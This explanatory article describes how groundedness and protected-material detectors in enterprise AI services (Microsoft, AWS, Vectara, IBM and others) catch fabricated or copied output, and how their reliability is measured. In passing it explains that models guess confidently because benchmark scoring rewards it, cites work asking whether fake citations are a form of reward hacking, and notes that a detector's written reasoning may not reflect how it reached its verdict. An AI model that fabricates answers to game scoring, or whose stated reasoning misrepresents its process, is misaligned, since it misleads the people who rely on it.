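# How enterprise AI services detect fabricated and copyrighted output, and how often they miss it

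## What are these checks looking for, and how is their reliability measured?

Enterprise AI services let a company build generative models into its own software, typically a chatbot, a search tool or a coding assistant. These are language models, which are trained on a very large body of text and produce their own by repeatedly predicting which word is likely to come next. Companies particularly worry that the output may contain hallucinations, which are statements that are false or that the company's own documents do not support, or may repeat somebody else's copyrighted writing or code. Many services therefore place detectors between the model and the user. A detector is any program that labels or scores output as a likely fabrication or a likely copy.

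### One request, from question to answer

Suppose a customer asks a bank's chatbot for the current interest rate. The model behind the chatbot was trained on text from before a cut-off date, and that text didn't include the bank's internal files. So the chatbot's software searches those files for relevant passages and adds them to the model's prompt, a method called retrieval-augmented generation (RAG). The model answers that the rate is 5%, but the retrieved passage gives 4.5% as of July 2024. Before the customer sees the answer, the software sends it to a detector along with the question and the passage. The detector compares the answer with the passage and flags the 5%.

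The retrieved passage is the grounding source, and groundedness is the degree to which it supports the statements in the answer. Many detectors compute a score and flag an answer once its score crosses a threshold. The bank can then choose to have its software show the answer anyway, block it or rewrite it. The example comes from Microsoft's *Groundedness detection*, the documentation for one such detector, in which the service returns a corrected sentence that gives the rate as 4.5%.

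*New sources of inaccuracy*, an article in a Harvard journal on misinformation, lists cases where hallucinations have already had consequences, including one in which Air Canada's chatbot misled a customer.

### Two senses of hallucination

The bank's exchange doesn't show whether 4.5% is the right rate. The bank may have raised its rate to 5% in the autumn of 2024 without replacing the document. If so, the flagged answer was true and the correction was false. The detector still worked correctly both times, because it checks only whether the document supports an answer.

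The word "hallucination" covers failures of both factuality (agreement with the world) and faithfulness (agreement with the source), and writers do not always say which they mean. OpenAI's *Why language models hallucinate* (2025), a post announcing a research paper of the same name, uses it for a confident answer that isn't true. *Rethinking Evaluation for LLM Hallucination Detection* (Chen, Padmanabhan and colleagues, 2026) measures answers only against the documents supplied, and acknowledges that this catches some statements "despite being factual". A detector that sees only the answer and the source can test only faithfulness. Microsoft blurs this distinction by describing ungrounded output as "non-factual or inaccurate", but the same page tells customers to keep their grounding sources accurate and up to date, which would be unnecessary if the check could establish truth by itself.

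An unfaithful statement can contradict the source or add something the source cannot verify. If a document gives an interest rate of 4.5%, "The interest rate is 5%" contradicts it. If the document doesn't mention repayment, a claim that early repayment costs nothing is an addition. Additions are harder to detect because a reviewer can compare a contradiction with the passage that rules it out, whereas a detector has to establish that no passage anywhere in the documents supports an addition. Researchers often call contradictions intrinsic and additions extrinsic, as Chen and colleagues do, but usage varies. *Why Language Models Hallucinate* (Kalai, Nachum and colleagues, 2025) uses "extrinsic" for output that contradicts the training data or external reality, which is closer to plain falsehood, so "contradicted" and "unverifiable" are safer terms.

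Most answers also contain several sentences, some good and some bad. In Chen and colleagues' test set, human annotators labelled each sentence as supported, contradicted, not mentioned or supplementary, and the whole answer took the strictest label given to any of its sentences. One unsupported sentence in ten was therefore enough to make the answer bad. A response-level detector gives one verdict on the whole answer, while a claim-level detector marks the statements at fault. A detector can do well at response level and still mark the wrong sentence, so scores at the two levels are not comparable.

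### Why models fabricate

Kalai and colleagues, three of whose four authors worked at OpenAI, trace fabrication to two stages of training. In the initial stage, pretraining, the model learns to match the statistical distribution of its training text. They prove that this produces errors even if every sentence in the text is true. The proof turns the language model into a classifier, which accepts a statement as valid when the model gives it a probability above a certain cut-off. They then test that classifier on an even mix of valid statements and random plausible errors, and show that

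error rate ≥ 2 × misclassification rate − |V|/|E| − δ

where V is the set of valid statements, E the set of plausible errors, and δ a measure of how far the model's probabilities are out of line with the training text. For somebody's birthday there are 364 wrong dates and one right one, so |V|/|E| is tiny, and pretraining tends to keep δ small. What remains is the misclassification rate. Where nothing in the data separates true statements from false ones, that rate is high and the model must often generate falsehoods. Birthdays are like this, because no pattern allows anyone to work out a date that the training text lacks or gives only in a single obituary. If 20% of the birthday facts in the training text appear exactly once, a pretrained model should get at least 20% of birthday facts wrong. Country capitals appear over and over, and models rarely miss them.

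Later training could teach a model to decline when it is unsure. On this account, however, most of the benchmarks on which developers compete give a point for a right answer and nothing for a wrong answer or "I don't know", so a guess can only help. *Evaluating large language models for accuracy incentivizes hallucinations* (Kalai, Nachum and colleagues, *Nature*, 2026) adds an experiment to this argument. Four leading models answered 4,326 factual questions twice each and abstained when their two answers disagreed. This safeguard cut errors, but it also lowered the share of questions that Google's Gemini 3 Pro got right from 71% to 61%, which would lower its score on an ordinary leaderboard. When each wrong answer lost a point, the safeguard raised the same model's average score from 0.43 to 0.52. The paper proposes stating the penalty in the question itself.

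This shows that the scoring rewards guessing, but *Are Fake Citations a Form of Reward Hacking?* (2026) points out that the analysis does not empirically separate how much of the fabrication in deployed models comes from the reward and how much from lack of knowledge. The most serious challenge comes from *Hallucinations Undermine Trust; Metacognition is a Way Forward* (Yona, Geva and Matias, 2026), though it was not written as a rebuttal. Yona, Geva and Matias conjecture that models may be unable to tell their correct answers from their mistakes, whatever the incentives. A model that is 60% confident in every answer and right 60% of the time is perfectly calibrated, but its confidence gives no hint of which answers are wrong. In their simulation of a well-calibrated model that errs on 25% of questions, reducing the error rate to 5% by abstaining meant discarding 52% of the correct answers.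 If the conjecture is right, better scoring would reduce fabrication, but only by withholding more correct answers than many users would accept.

The conjecture is unproven, and those who proposed it concede that better methods might yet extract a sharper signal from inside the models. But the drop from 71% to 61% in the *Nature* experiment is a loss of this kind. *Incentives or Ontology?* (Ackermann and Emanuilov, 2025) goes further, arguing that the architecture of current models gives them no internal basis for deciding when to abstain, and that only an outside check can eliminate hallucination. That is hard to reconcile with how models now behave. When the blogger behind *Paper close reading* put the birthday question from the OpenAI paper to Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.3, both declined to give a date. Ackermann and Emanuilov would call this a learned pattern of words, and it may be, but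 the models still abstained when they should have. On any of these accounts, some confident errors get through, so a company has reason to compare answers with an outside document.

### Why models copy

Copying has nearly the opposite cause. A model gets better at predicting a passage each time it appears in training, and after enough repetitions the model can reproduce it word for word, which is called memorisation. *FictionalQA* (2025) describes the effect of repetition as the most widely corroborated result in memorisation research, and adds that larger models memorise more, and after fewer repetitions. *The Landscape of Memorization in LLMs* (Xiong, Zhao and colleagues, 2025) reviews an experiment in which models trained on unfiltered text emitted ten times as much memorised material as models trained on text with the duplicates removed. It also reports that models are more likely to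 memorise passages that appear late in training, and more likely to continue a passage word for word when the prompt contains a longer extract from it.

Repetition in the training data is not the only reason models reproduce text. *Recite, Reconstruct, Recollect* (2024) distinguishes reciting heavily duplicated text from reconstructing predictable boilerplate and from recollecting passages that occurred only rarely in training. Models can also piece a memory together from several partly overlapping passages, according to *Beyond the Black Box* (2026), a survey of theory about language models. Copying also depends on chance. *Probabilistic "Copies" in Generative AI Models* (2026) describes experiments that ran the same prompts hundreds or thousands of times. For many works, it reports, one exact copy of fifty tokens (words or fragments of words) might come with hundreds of outputs that were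 not exact copies, although many of these were nearly exact. A single run without copying therefore shows very little about whether a model will copy a given book.

### Missing support and matching text

Fabricated and copyrighted output call for different detectors, and Microsoft sells both kinds. A groundedness detector compares an answer with source documents that the customer supplies, and flags the answer when they don't support it. A protected-material detector scans output for known text, such as song lyrics, articles and recipes, and flags any match. Protected material is text or code that a service has listed as copyrighted or otherwise owned.

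Groundedness checks and copy detection can't replace each other. If the retrieval step fetches a newspaper article and the model repeats three paragraphs of it word for word, the answer is fully grounded but may infringe the newspaper's copyright. An invented interest rate, on the other hand, matches no protected work. A groundedness check has to judge meaning, because a faithful paraphrase may share few words with its source, while one altered digit can falsify a sentence that otherwise repeats the source exactly. Copy detection mostly compares wording against a list of works, so it can't flag copying from a work that isn't on the list. It also needs a rule for near-copies. One rule that Xiong and colleagues describe divides the number of edits needed to turn the output into the original by the length, and treats any result below a chosen limit as a match.

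### Measuring a detector

The same arithmetic applies to both kinds of detector. Suppose 100 of 1,000 answers are bad, and a detector flags 80% of the bad answers and 10% of the good ones. It catches 80 bad answers and misses 20. It also raises 90 false alarms among the 900 good answers and passes the other 810. In total, it flags 170 answers and passes 830.

| Measure | What it is | Calculation | Result |
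|---|---|---|---|
| Recall | Share of bad answers that the detector flags | 80 / 100 | 80% |
| Miss rate | Share of bad answers that it passes | 20 / 100 | 20% |
| False alarm rate | Share of good answers that it flags | 90 / 900 | 10% |
| Precision | Share of flagged answers that are in fact bad | 80 / 170 | 47% |
| Bad answers among those passed | Share of passed answers that are in fact bad | 20 / 830 | 2.4% |
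| F1 | Harmonic mean of precision and recall | 2 × 0.47 × 0.80 / (0.47 + 0.80) | 0.59 |
| Balanced accuracy | Average of recall and the share of good answers passed | (80% + 90%) / 2 | 85% |

More than half of the flags are wrong, even though the detector wrongly flags only one good answer in ten, because good answers outnumber bad ones nine to one. The detector still reduces the share of bad answers that users see from 10% to 2.4%, if the company blocks whatever it flags. The table omits plain accuracy, the share of all verdicts that are correct, because a program that never flagged anything would score 90%, higher than this detector's 89%. Balanced accuracy would give that program 50%, the same as a coin toss.

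Precision and F1 depend heavily on how common bad answers are. If only 10 of the 1,000 answers are bad, the same detector catches 8 and raises 99 false alarms, so precision falls to about 7% and F1 to 0.14. If 350 are bad, precision is 81% and F1 is 0.81. Balanced accuracy is 85% in both cases. Published test sets tend to contain many bad answers. In four that Chen and colleagues compare, the share ranges from 29% to 50%. In their own set it is 35%, partly because they picked questions where a model's answer shared little wording with the reference answer. A company whose chatbot gets one answer in fifty wrong can therefore expect far lower precision than a detector achieves on such a test set.

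All the figures in the table are for one threshold. If the operator sets it so that the detector flags more readily, recall and false alarms both rise. AUROC, the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve, summarises performance across all thresholds. The curve plots recall against the false alarm rate as the threshold changes, and the area under it equals the chance that a randomly chosen bad answer gets a more suspicious score than a randomly chosen good one. A perfect detector has an AUROC of 1.0, and random scores give 0.5. A detector with a fairly high AUROC can still lose many correct answers. The simulated model that lost 52% of its correct answers had an AUROC of 0.71, and Yona and colleagues calculate that the loss would still be about 28% at 0.85 and would fall below 5% only at 0.95 or more. They recommend publishing the full trade-off between errors and lost answers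 instead of a single number.

All of these measures also depend on knowing which answers are bad, which is difficult for long documents. Chen and colleagues' trained annotators were right about 77% of the time individually and 89% of the time when two of them agreed, so some sentences in the test set went to as many as six people. To save money, many developers instead use an LLM judge, a language model prompted to decide whether an answer is correct or supported. Chen and colleagues tested one detector, itself a prompted language model, and found that its F1 was 0.93 against labels from such a judge but 0.69 against the human labels.

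## How can software tell whether an answer is supported by its source?

Suppose a shop's chatbot retrieves two passages from its help pages. One reads, "Customers may return unused items within 30 days of delivery for a full refund." The other reads, "Refunds go to the card used for the purchase." The chatbot answers: "Customers may return unused items within 60 days of delivery for a full refund. The money goes back to the card they paid with." The sentence about the card is an accurate paraphrase, but the sentence about returns copies the source word for word except that it changes 30 days to 60.

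A hallucination here means a statement that the supplied passages do not support. A groundedness detector should flag the 60-day sentence as a hallucination and pass the sentence about the card. Developers can build such a detector by comparing the texts as vectors, by classifying whether one text follows from the other, by prompting a large language model, or by training a small model to reason about the question.

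### Similarity between vectors

An embedding model converts a text into a vector, which is a long list of numbers (3,072 of them in one OpenAI model). Its training gives texts with similar meanings vectors that point in similar directions. The usual measure of similarity is the cosine of the angle between two vectors u and v:

cos(u, v) = (u · v) / (‖u‖ ‖v‖)

The numerator multiplies the vectors number by number and adds up the results, and the denominator cancels out their lengths. The cosine is 1 when the vectors point the same way and 0 when they are at right angles. Sinha's detector in *The Semantic Illusion* (2025) compares the answer with every retrieved passage and subtracts the highest cosine from 1. A high result means no passage resembles the answer.

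The weakness is easy to calculate with a cruder vector that only counts words. The source sentence about returns has 14 different words. The 60-day sentence shares 13 of them, so the cosine is 13/14, or 0.93. A correct paraphrase, "You have 30 days after delivery to send back anything unused and recover the price", has 15 words and shares only four with the source. Its cosine is 4/√(14 × 15), or 0.28, far lower than the wrong sentence's.

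A real embedding model would do better with the paraphrase, because it places "send back" close to "return", but it would help much less with the number. The figures 30 and 60 appear in similar sentences, and nothing else in the copied sentence has changed, so the new figure barely changes the vector. If the shop set its threshold strictly enough to catch the 60, it would also flag many accurate paraphrases.

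Sinha's experiments fit this account. When the wrong answers were swapped in from other questions, a score that combined embedding similarity with two other measures separated good from bad perfectly, averaging 0.11 for good answers and 0.49 for bad ones. When ChatGPT wrote plausible wrong answers instead, the averages were 0.30 and 0.33, and an embedding threshold that caught about 95% of the bad answers also flagged every good one. Sinha concludes that detection by similarity fails on realistic errors. The evidence is persuasive for embeddings, but Sinha goes too far in extending the conclusion to entailment classifiers. A pair of stronger entailment classifiers in the same test wrongly flagged 57% of good answers, which is poor but better than the embedding threshold.

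Similarity checks cost very little. Sinha spent less than a dollar on rented computing, and a RAG system usually already has embeddings of its passages because it uses them for retrieval. The check can show which passage is closest to the answer, but the cosine score doesn't show which word is wrong. The check is suited to catching gross failures, such as an answer about delivery times to a question about refunds.

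### Entailment, sentence by sentence

Natural language inference (NLI) is a stricter test. A classifier takes two texts, a premise and a hypothesis, and estimates whether the premise entails the hypothesis, contradicts it or does neither. In a groundedness check, the premise is a source passage and the hypothesis is part of the answer. An NLI classifier usually processes both texts together, so it can compare the 60 in the answer directly with the 30 in the source, whereas an embedding model compresses each text into a vector before any comparison.

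Software can also take account of which statement is supposed to support the other. Vectara, a company that sells RAG services, publishes a detector called HHEM (the Hughes Hallucination Evaluation Model), which scores support from 0 to 1. Given the premise "Mark Wahlberg was a fan of Manny", it scores the hypothesis "Manny was a fan of Mark Wahlberg" at 0.05, even though the two sentences contain the same words and the cosine similarity of their word counts is therefore 1. HHEM scores being in California at 0.65 as support for being in the United States, and the reverse at 0.13.

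To check a whole answer, the software splits it into sentences and scores each sentence against each passage. It keeps the best score for each sentence, then takes the worst of those as the score for the answer. Suppose the classifier gives the shop's answer these probabilities of entailment:

| Sentence in the answer | Returns passage | Payments passage | Best score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Customers may return unused items within 60 days… | 0.04 | 0.01 | 0.04 |
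| The money goes back to the card they paid with. | 0.03 | 0.94 | 0.94 |

The answer scores 0.04 and fails. In Sinha's notation, with d for a passage and rⱼ for a sentence of the answer, the suspicion score is

1 − minⱼ max_d P(d entails rⱼ)

Each sentence keeps its highest score across the source passages, because one supporting passage is enough. The answer as a whole is then scored by its weakest sentence, since a single unsupported claim makes it unreliable. Averaging the sentence scores would hide the error in a longer answer. For example, nine sentences at 0.94 and one at 0.04 average 0.85, which looks safe.

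Scoring an answer by its lowest-scoring sentence makes false alarms more likely as answers get longer. If a classifier wrongly fails 2% of supported sentences, and its mistakes are independent, it will fail about 18% of ten-sentence answers in which every sentence is supported.

One sentence can also contain several claims. The shop's sentence about returns contains four: the items must be unused, the window is 60 days, it runs from delivery, and the refund is full. Many systems use a language model to break sentences into such atomic claims, so that the check can isolate the 60 days. Checking each claim separately adds a lot of work. In an example from *MiniCheck* (2024), a paper by Tang, Laban and Durrett, biographies of 110 to 150 words break down into 26 to 41 facts each. Checking every fact in one biography against five documents takes 130 to 205 comparisons.

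Tang and colleagues tested whether splitting sentences improves accuracy. Across ten datasets, it multiplied the cost by two to four without a consistent gain. GPT-4's balanced accuracy rose by 0.3 points, while their own best model's fell by 1.4. They advise against splitting until it clearly improves accuracy, though they acknowledge that it helps locate errors. Taking sentences out of context also causes a problem, because "the money" in the shop's answer is unclear without the sentence before it. Tang and colleagues had GPT-4 rewrite such sentences to stand alone, but this did not help on their test sets. They still expect rewriting to matter in RAG, where a vague sentence makes a poor search query.

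### Classifiers trained for the job

General NLI classifiers learn mainly from pairs of short sentences, but in a RAG system they have to check fluent answers with small errors against pages of text. Several groups have therefore trained classifiers specifically for groundedness, which differ mostly in where their examples of unsupported answers come from.

Vectara trained the first version of HHEM on general NLI data and then on three datasets that require close reading. FEVER pairs claims with evidence from Wikipedia. VitaminC contains pairs of nearly identical passages, one supporting a claim and the other refuting it. PAWS contains pairs of sentences that share most of their words but may differ in meaning. VitaminC most resembles the refund case, where a small edit can also reverse the verdict. This version of HHEM could process only 512 tokens, including both the source and the answer.

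The later open version, HHEM-2.1-Open, has no fixed limit on length. Its training data are mostly secret. In *Benchmarking LLM Faithfulness in RAG with Evolving Leaderboards*, a paper written largely at Vectara, Tamber, Bao and colleagues (2025) disclose only that the data include RAGTruth, a collection of model answers in which people marked the unsupported words. To show the progress between versions, Vectara uses a passage about the film *Boyhood* that names neither its director nor its writers. A chatbot's summary of the passage named both. The first open version of HHEM gave the summary 0.98, close to full support, and HHEM-2.1 gave it 0.26.

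HHEM-2.1-Open has 110 million parameters (the adjustable numbers inside a model), which is very small by current standards. It uses less than 600 megabytes of memory and takes about 1.5 seconds to check 2,000 tokens on an ordinary processor. It gives one score for all the text it receives, so if the shop submitted its whole answer, a low score would not show which sentence was wrong. Long sources can also make it less accurate. In Vectara's *Hallucination Detection*, a comparison meant to promote the company's paid version, the open model's balanced accuracy fell from 72% to 63% on the longer sources in one test set. On another set it rose with length, so length alone doesn't explain the drop.

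Tang and colleagues generated training data for MiniCheck because collections of real, labelled errors are small and mostly used for testing. They started with a claim written by a person and had GPT-3.5 split it into facts. For each fact, GPT-4 wrote two sentences that support it only in combination, and then a document containing all the sentences. Leaving out one sentence produced a second document that no longer supported the claim. For the shop, the claim might be that a customer can return a parcel delivered on 1 March until 31 March. One sentence would give the delivery date and the other the 30-day window, and the claim would be unsupported if either were missing. Because both documents cover the same topic, a model can't learn to tell them apart by topic.

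A second procedure starts with real documents. GPT-4 summarises part of a document, the software deletes sentences from that part one at a time, and GPT-4 checks which facts in the summary the remaining text still supports after each deletion. The two procedures produced about 14,000 examples. For the best version, which has 770 million parameters, Tang and colleagues added 21,000 examples that earlier models had got wrong from ANLI, an NLI dataset.

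That version came close to GPT-4's accuracy on 13,000 test claims and cost about $0.24 in computing, compared with $107 for GPT-4 at 2024 prices. MiniCheck scores one sentence at a time, so it could point the shop to the sentence about returns, but not to the number in it. It also groups contradictions with unsupported additions, so the shop would not learn whether its help pages give a different figure or no figure at all.

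IBM's Granite Guardian is a broader safety model that also screens for problems such as violence and profanity. In *Granite Guardian*, Padhi, Nagireddy and colleagues (2024) describe building the first versions by further training IBM's own language models, with 2 billion and 8 billion parameters. To train the models to judge groundedness, they took questions, passages and correct answers from two question-answering datasets, HotPotQA and SQuAD v2, as good examples. For bad examples, they had a language model write plausible but incorrect answers to the same questions. They also added two general NLI datasets.

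Granite Guardian answers "yes" if the text is ungrounded and "no" if it isn't. Version 3.3 can also write out its reasoning first. In an example from IBM, the source says an Andy Warhol film was first shown on 16 July 1964, but the answer gives 24 December 1922, the birth date of the man who showed it. The model's output lists the relevant sentences, explains the mismatch and identifies "on December 24, 1922" as the faulty words. An explanation like this would direct the shop to the 60. But IBM's *Granite Guardian 4.1 8B*, the documentation for the April 2026 version, warns that such reasoning may not reflect how the model reached its verdict. IBM recommends models of this size for monitoring and spot checks, where moderate cost and delay are acceptable.

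Some detectors are much larger. *HalluGuard* (Bergeron, Buhnila and colleagues, 2025) reports that Lynx, an open model from Patronus AI, comes in versions with 8 billion and 70 billion parameters. The larger version is more than 600 times the size of HHEM-2.1-Open, so few companies could run it on ordinary office hardware.

Token-level detectors such as LettuceDetect locate errors most precisely. The classifier gives each token in the answer a probability of being unsupported, and the software joins neighbouring flagged tokens into a span. In the shop's answer, the detector should ideally mark only "60". Training requires examples in which someone has marked the exact words at fault, as in RAGTruth, which takes longer than judging a whole answer. The detector also doesn't explain its marks, so an employee must still find the 30-day rule in the source.

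### Language models as judges

An LLM judge needs no special training. The software gives a general-purpose model the source, the answer and instructions, and asks whether the source supports the answer. The system described in *A Hybrid Retrieval and Reranking Framework for Evidence-Grounded Retrieval-Augmented Generation* (2026) first divides the answer into claims. It then gives the judge the user's question, one claim and the retrieved passages, with instructions to use no outside knowledge and to return its verdict in a fixed format.

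The ban on outside knowledge matters because a large model's training data include many returns policies. If 60 days is a common period, or was this shop's policy a few years ago, the judge may accept the claim as plausible. The instruction reduces that risk but can't remove what the model has learned.

The prompt also has to define support. The prompt in *RankJudge* (2026) tells the judge to accept paraphrases and reasonable inferences from several statements, and to reject invented details and unsupported extrapolation. A judge following these rules should fail "60 days" but could pass or fail "about a month". Two companies that use the same model but define support differently in their prompts may get different verdicts on the same answer.

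Many prompts tell the judge to reason before it gives a verdict. A language model writes word by word, so the verdict can draw on reasoning the judge has already written, such as a note that the source gives 30 days and the answer gives 60. If the judge gives its verdict first, it can use the explanation only to justify a decision it has already made.

When a source is long, a judge that receives all of it at once may miss a small contradiction, while one that receives a single chunk may lack the evidence it needs. *Retromorphic Testing with Hierarchical Verification for Hallucination Detection in RAG* (2026) proposes combining the two approaches. The judge checks each claim against overlapping chunks, then against the full text, using the earlier results as guidance. In the shop's case, the first check would find the mismatch with the 30-day rule, and the second could show whether another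 page extends the period to 60 days at Christmas.

Judges may not benefit from claim splitting any more than classifiers do. Tamber and colleagues found that GPT-4o's balanced accuracy averaged 73% when it checked lists of claims and 77% when it checked whole summaries, but they worded the prompts for the two tasks differently, so splitting may not have caused the lower score.

Judges are slower and more expensive than classifiers. In *HHEM 2.1*, a post announcing its detector of that name, Vectara reports that RAGAS, a judge that splits answers into claims, took up to 35 seconds with GPT-4 on a 4,096-token source, while HHEM-2.1 took 0.6 seconds on a consumer graphics card. Vectara sells the faster product, and the GPT-4 in its test dates from 2023, so the gap may be smaller today. It is unlikely to disappear, though, because a judge that writes out its reasoning has to generate far more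 text than a classifier that returns one number. Vectara also found that GPT-4's precision and recall differed sharply from earlier published results with the same prompt, and suspects that OpenAI had updated the model in between. A company that rents its judge could likewise see its error rates change even if it changed nothing.

### Giving the judge worked examples

Tamber and colleagues propose FaithJudge, a method that helps a judge assess a summary by showing it where other summaries of the same article went wrong. They used FaithBench, a set of 75 articles, each summarised by ten language models. Human annotators had marked the faulty passages in the summaries, linked them to the source and labelled how serious they were. When the judge assesses one summary, it receives the other nine summaries of that article with these annotations.

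With the examples, OpenAI's o3-mini, set to reason at length, reached a balanced accuracy of 84% on FaithBench, compared with 69% at best with ordinary prompts. As the number of examples grew, the judge caught more bad summaries but also wrongly flagged slightly more good ones. It still passed 50 of the 84 summaries whose worst fault was adding something true but absent from the article.

FaithJudge works only when people have already annotated other answers based on the same source. This suits Vectara's leaderboard, which tests every new model on the same articles. A live chatbot retrieves different passages for each question and usually has no annotations for them. The shop could use the method for its returns page if customers ask about returns often enough to justify having staff annotate a batch of answers.

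Even with examples, the choice of judge matters. Tamber and colleagues used three models to judge o3-mini's answers to 511 tasks. Google's Gemini 2.0 Flash counted 29 hallucinated answers, o3-mini itself counted 64, and Meta's Llama 4 Maverick counted 94. None of the three ranked itself first, but with only three models this is weak evidence against developers' common worry that a judge will favour its own output. The spread from 29 to 94 is still wide enough that a single judge's count should not be treated as a measurement of the true rate.

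### Small models trained to reason

HalluGuard-4B is a 4-billion-parameter model designed to give written reasoning, as a judge does, while being cheap enough for a company to run on its own hardware. Bergeron, the lead author, works at a bank in Luxembourg, and the paper stresses that staff in regulated businesses need to see which passage supports or contradicts a claim.

Bergeron and colleagues filtered 250,000 web documents down to 86,024. Llama-3.3-70B, a much larger open model, rewrote each document in one of 18 styles, such as a formal letter or a meeting summary, so that the training text would not all read like web pages. The model then wrote one claim for each document. Half of the claims follow from their documents, a quarter contradict them and a quarter add something the documents do not contain.

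These examples could train a model to give verdicts, but not to explain them. So Bergeron and colleagues gave every document and claim to two more models, Qwen3-32B and the very small Qwen3-0.6B, and provisionally treated the larger model's response as the better one. They discarded cases where the larger model's verdict disagreed with the intended label, then those where two other models did not both prefer its response. They trained HalluGuard on the remaining 75,360 pairs of responses, using a method that makes the preferred response in each pair more probable and the rejected one less probable. Training took 16 hours on one high-end graphics processor.

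HalluGuard writes out its reasoning, then returns a label, "grounded" or "hallucinated", and a justification that cites the document. For the 60-day sentence, a good justification would quote the 30-day rule beside it. Switching off the reasoning lowered the model's average balanced accuracy over eleven test sets from 75.7% to 67.6%. But generating the reasoning delays the verdict.

A fluent justification can fail to match its verdict. Bergeron and colleagues reproduce a response in which Qwen3-0.6B labels a claim about a church more than 850 years old as hallucinated, then quotes the sentence that confirms the church's age. The response was used as a rejected example in HalluGuard's training, which discouraged such mistakes. GPT-4o rated HalluGuard's justifications about as highly as those of Qwen3-32B, but the paper reports no human rating of them. The shop's staff would still have to check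 whether the quotation supports the label.

The training data may also leave the model less able to catch errors like the 60. The instructions for contradictory claims required statements "identifiable as incorrect upon a quick read". In the paper's example, the document reports a record high for Apple's shares and the claim is that they fell sharply. A single altered number inside a copied sentence is harder to notice. The filtering may have made this worse, because it discarded cases where Qwen3-32B disagreed with the label, which removes difficult examples as well as mislabelled ones.

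### Errors that the design leaves out

Suppose another page on the shop's site gives loyalty-scheme members 15 extra days. The claim "Members have 45 days to return items" is then correct, but no single page entails it. A detector that scores one passage at a time and keeps the best score will raise a false alarm. MiniCheck rests on the assumption that one document can support each claim, and Tang and colleagues note that their test sets do not require evidence from several documents. Joining the pages into one premise helps if the classifier can process text of that length. A judge or a reasoning model can check the claim against all the pages at once.

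Checking the 45-day claim also requires adding 30 and 15. HHEM and MiniCheck produce a score directly from the text, with no separate step for the addition. They may still get it right if their training included similar cases, but the method doesn't ensure it. A model that writes out its reasoning can do the addition, and an employee can check it.

Negation causes two problems. The first is that an embedding changes little when "can" becomes "cannot", though NLI models are trained to detect such direct contradictions. The second, harder problem is verifying claims of absence. If the chatbot adds that the shop charges no fee for returns, and the help pages never mention fees, no passage confirms or refutes the claim. A strict judge would flag it as unsupported, but the *RankJudge* prompt tells the judge not to extract such claims unless the source directly contradicts them, on the grounds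 that absence can't be verified one claim at a time. A customer could then rely on the no-fee claim even though it was never checked.

All of these methods miss omissions because they check only what the answer contains. If the returns page excludes sale items and the chatbot leaves that out, every sentence may be supported by the page, yet the customer is misinformed. Tamber and colleagues acknowledge a related gap in their evaluation: a model could avoid hallucination simply by copying the article. IBM offers a separate check for answer relevance, which covers key details that the user asked for and the answer omits. That check may still miss the sale exclusion if the customer didn't know to ask about it.

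Even a perfect detector cannot tell whether an answer is true if the source is wrong, as with the bank's outdated interest rate. HHEM, for instance, scores the true sentence "The capital of France is Paris" at 0.01 against the premise "The capital of France is Berlin". A wrong source can also let an error through. If an old page with a 60-day window is still in the index, the best-passage rule will score the 60-day sentence near 1, even though the current page contradicts it. *Two-Sided Conformal Evidence Sets for Retrieval-Augmented Generation* (2026) proposes returning two sets of passages for each claim, one that supports it and one that refutes it. An employee could then see that the two pages conflict and remove the old one.

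## What do the Microsoft, Amazon and Google checks do?

Microsoft, Amazon and Google all sell cloud groundedness detectors, which check whether an answer is supported by its source text. A customer's software sends both texts to the service and receives a verdict or score. Customers can't see the model that does the checking, so they rely mainly on the vendor's documentation to interpret the result. Amazon also sells Automated Reasoning checks, which translate a company's rules into formal logic and test whether an answer can be proved from them.

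### Microsoft: groundedness detection

Microsoft's detector is part of Azure AI Content Safety, a set of filters for text and images. In December 2025 Microsoft still labelled it a preview, meaning it had not reached general release.

Each request contains the answer, the source text and two settings. The task setting is either summarisation or question answering, and a question-answering request also includes the user's question. The domain setting is either medical, which also covers scientific text, or generic. Microsoft says both settings adjust the detector's sensitivity, but doesn't say by how much or in which direction. A hospital that chooses "medical" can't tell from the documentation whether to expect more false alarms or more misses.

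The customer also chooses a mode. Non-reasoning mode is fast and returns a verdict of grounded or ungrounded without a detailed explanation. Reasoning mode explains what is wrong with each unsupported segment. Microsoft recommends the fast mode for live applications and the reasoning mode for development and debugging. A shop using the fast mode would learn that its chatbot's answer about returns was ungrounded, but would not be told that the source gives 30 days instead of 60. Microsoft lists no score threshold among the options, so the customer has no direct way to accept more false alarms in exchange for fewer misses.

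Microsoft's service supports only English, but it doesn't reject text in other languages. A company with French customers would still receive verdicts and might not realise they are less reliable.

An optional correction feature, also in preview, rewrites unsupported text to agree with the source. In the bank example, where the chatbot answered 5%, the corrected sentence reads, "The interest rate is 4.5%." The source supports that rate only for July 2024, but the correction omits the date and so presents an old figure as the current one.

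In another of Microsoft's examples, a patient is called Kevin in the summary but Jane in the source, so the service changes the name to Jane. If the system had retrieved the wrong patient's record, the same correction would replace the right name with a wrong one. Staff would have more reason to check the record if the service flagged the mismatch instead of producing a summary that looks finished.

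In all four of Microsoft's examples, the service replaces one value with another. None covers an added claim, such as a statement that early repayment is free when the source never mentions repayment. In such cases the service has no correct value to insert, and Microsoft doesn't explain in the guide whether the service deletes, softens or keeps the claim.

Microsoft tells customers on its product page that they can "ensure outputs are reliable, accurate, and grounded in data". But its guide to the detector doesn't state the miss rate, the false alarm rate or how often corrections are right.

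### Amazon: contextual grounding

Amazon Web Services (AWS) offers its groundedness check through Bedrock, a service for building software on language models. The check is one of Bedrock's Guardrails, a group of filters that customers can switch on separately. AWS's *Use contextual grounding check to filter hallucinations in responses* describes a request containing the source, the user's question and the answer. The service returns a grounding score, for how well the source supports the answer, and a relevance score, for how well the answer addresses the question.

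AWS scores answers for grounding and relevance, and describes those that fail on either score as hallucinations. Suppose the source names the capitals of the UK and Japan, and the user asks for Japan's. "The capital of Japan is London" gets a low grounding score. "The capital of UK is London" is true and supported by the source, but it gets a low relevance score because it doesn't answer the question. A company that counts its blocked answers may therefore overestimate how often its chatbot makes things up.

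The customer sets a threshold from 0 to 0.99 for each score and decides whether the service blocks a failing answer or only reports it. AWS points out that a higher threshold lets fewer hallucinations through. A higher threshold also blocks more good answers, and the AWS guide gives no figures for either effect.

The results depend heavily on which of two tiers the customer uses. Classic, the default, lowers the grounding score for anything the source doesn't state, including reasonable inferences and conversational phrasing. A friendly opening line could therefore lower a correct answer's score, and AWS doesn't support Classic for conversational chatbots. Standard allows reasoning and small talk, scores different wordings of the same answer more consistently, and supports more languages than Classic, which covers only English, French and Spanish. For conversational uses, AWS suggests starting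 with both thresholds at 0.7.

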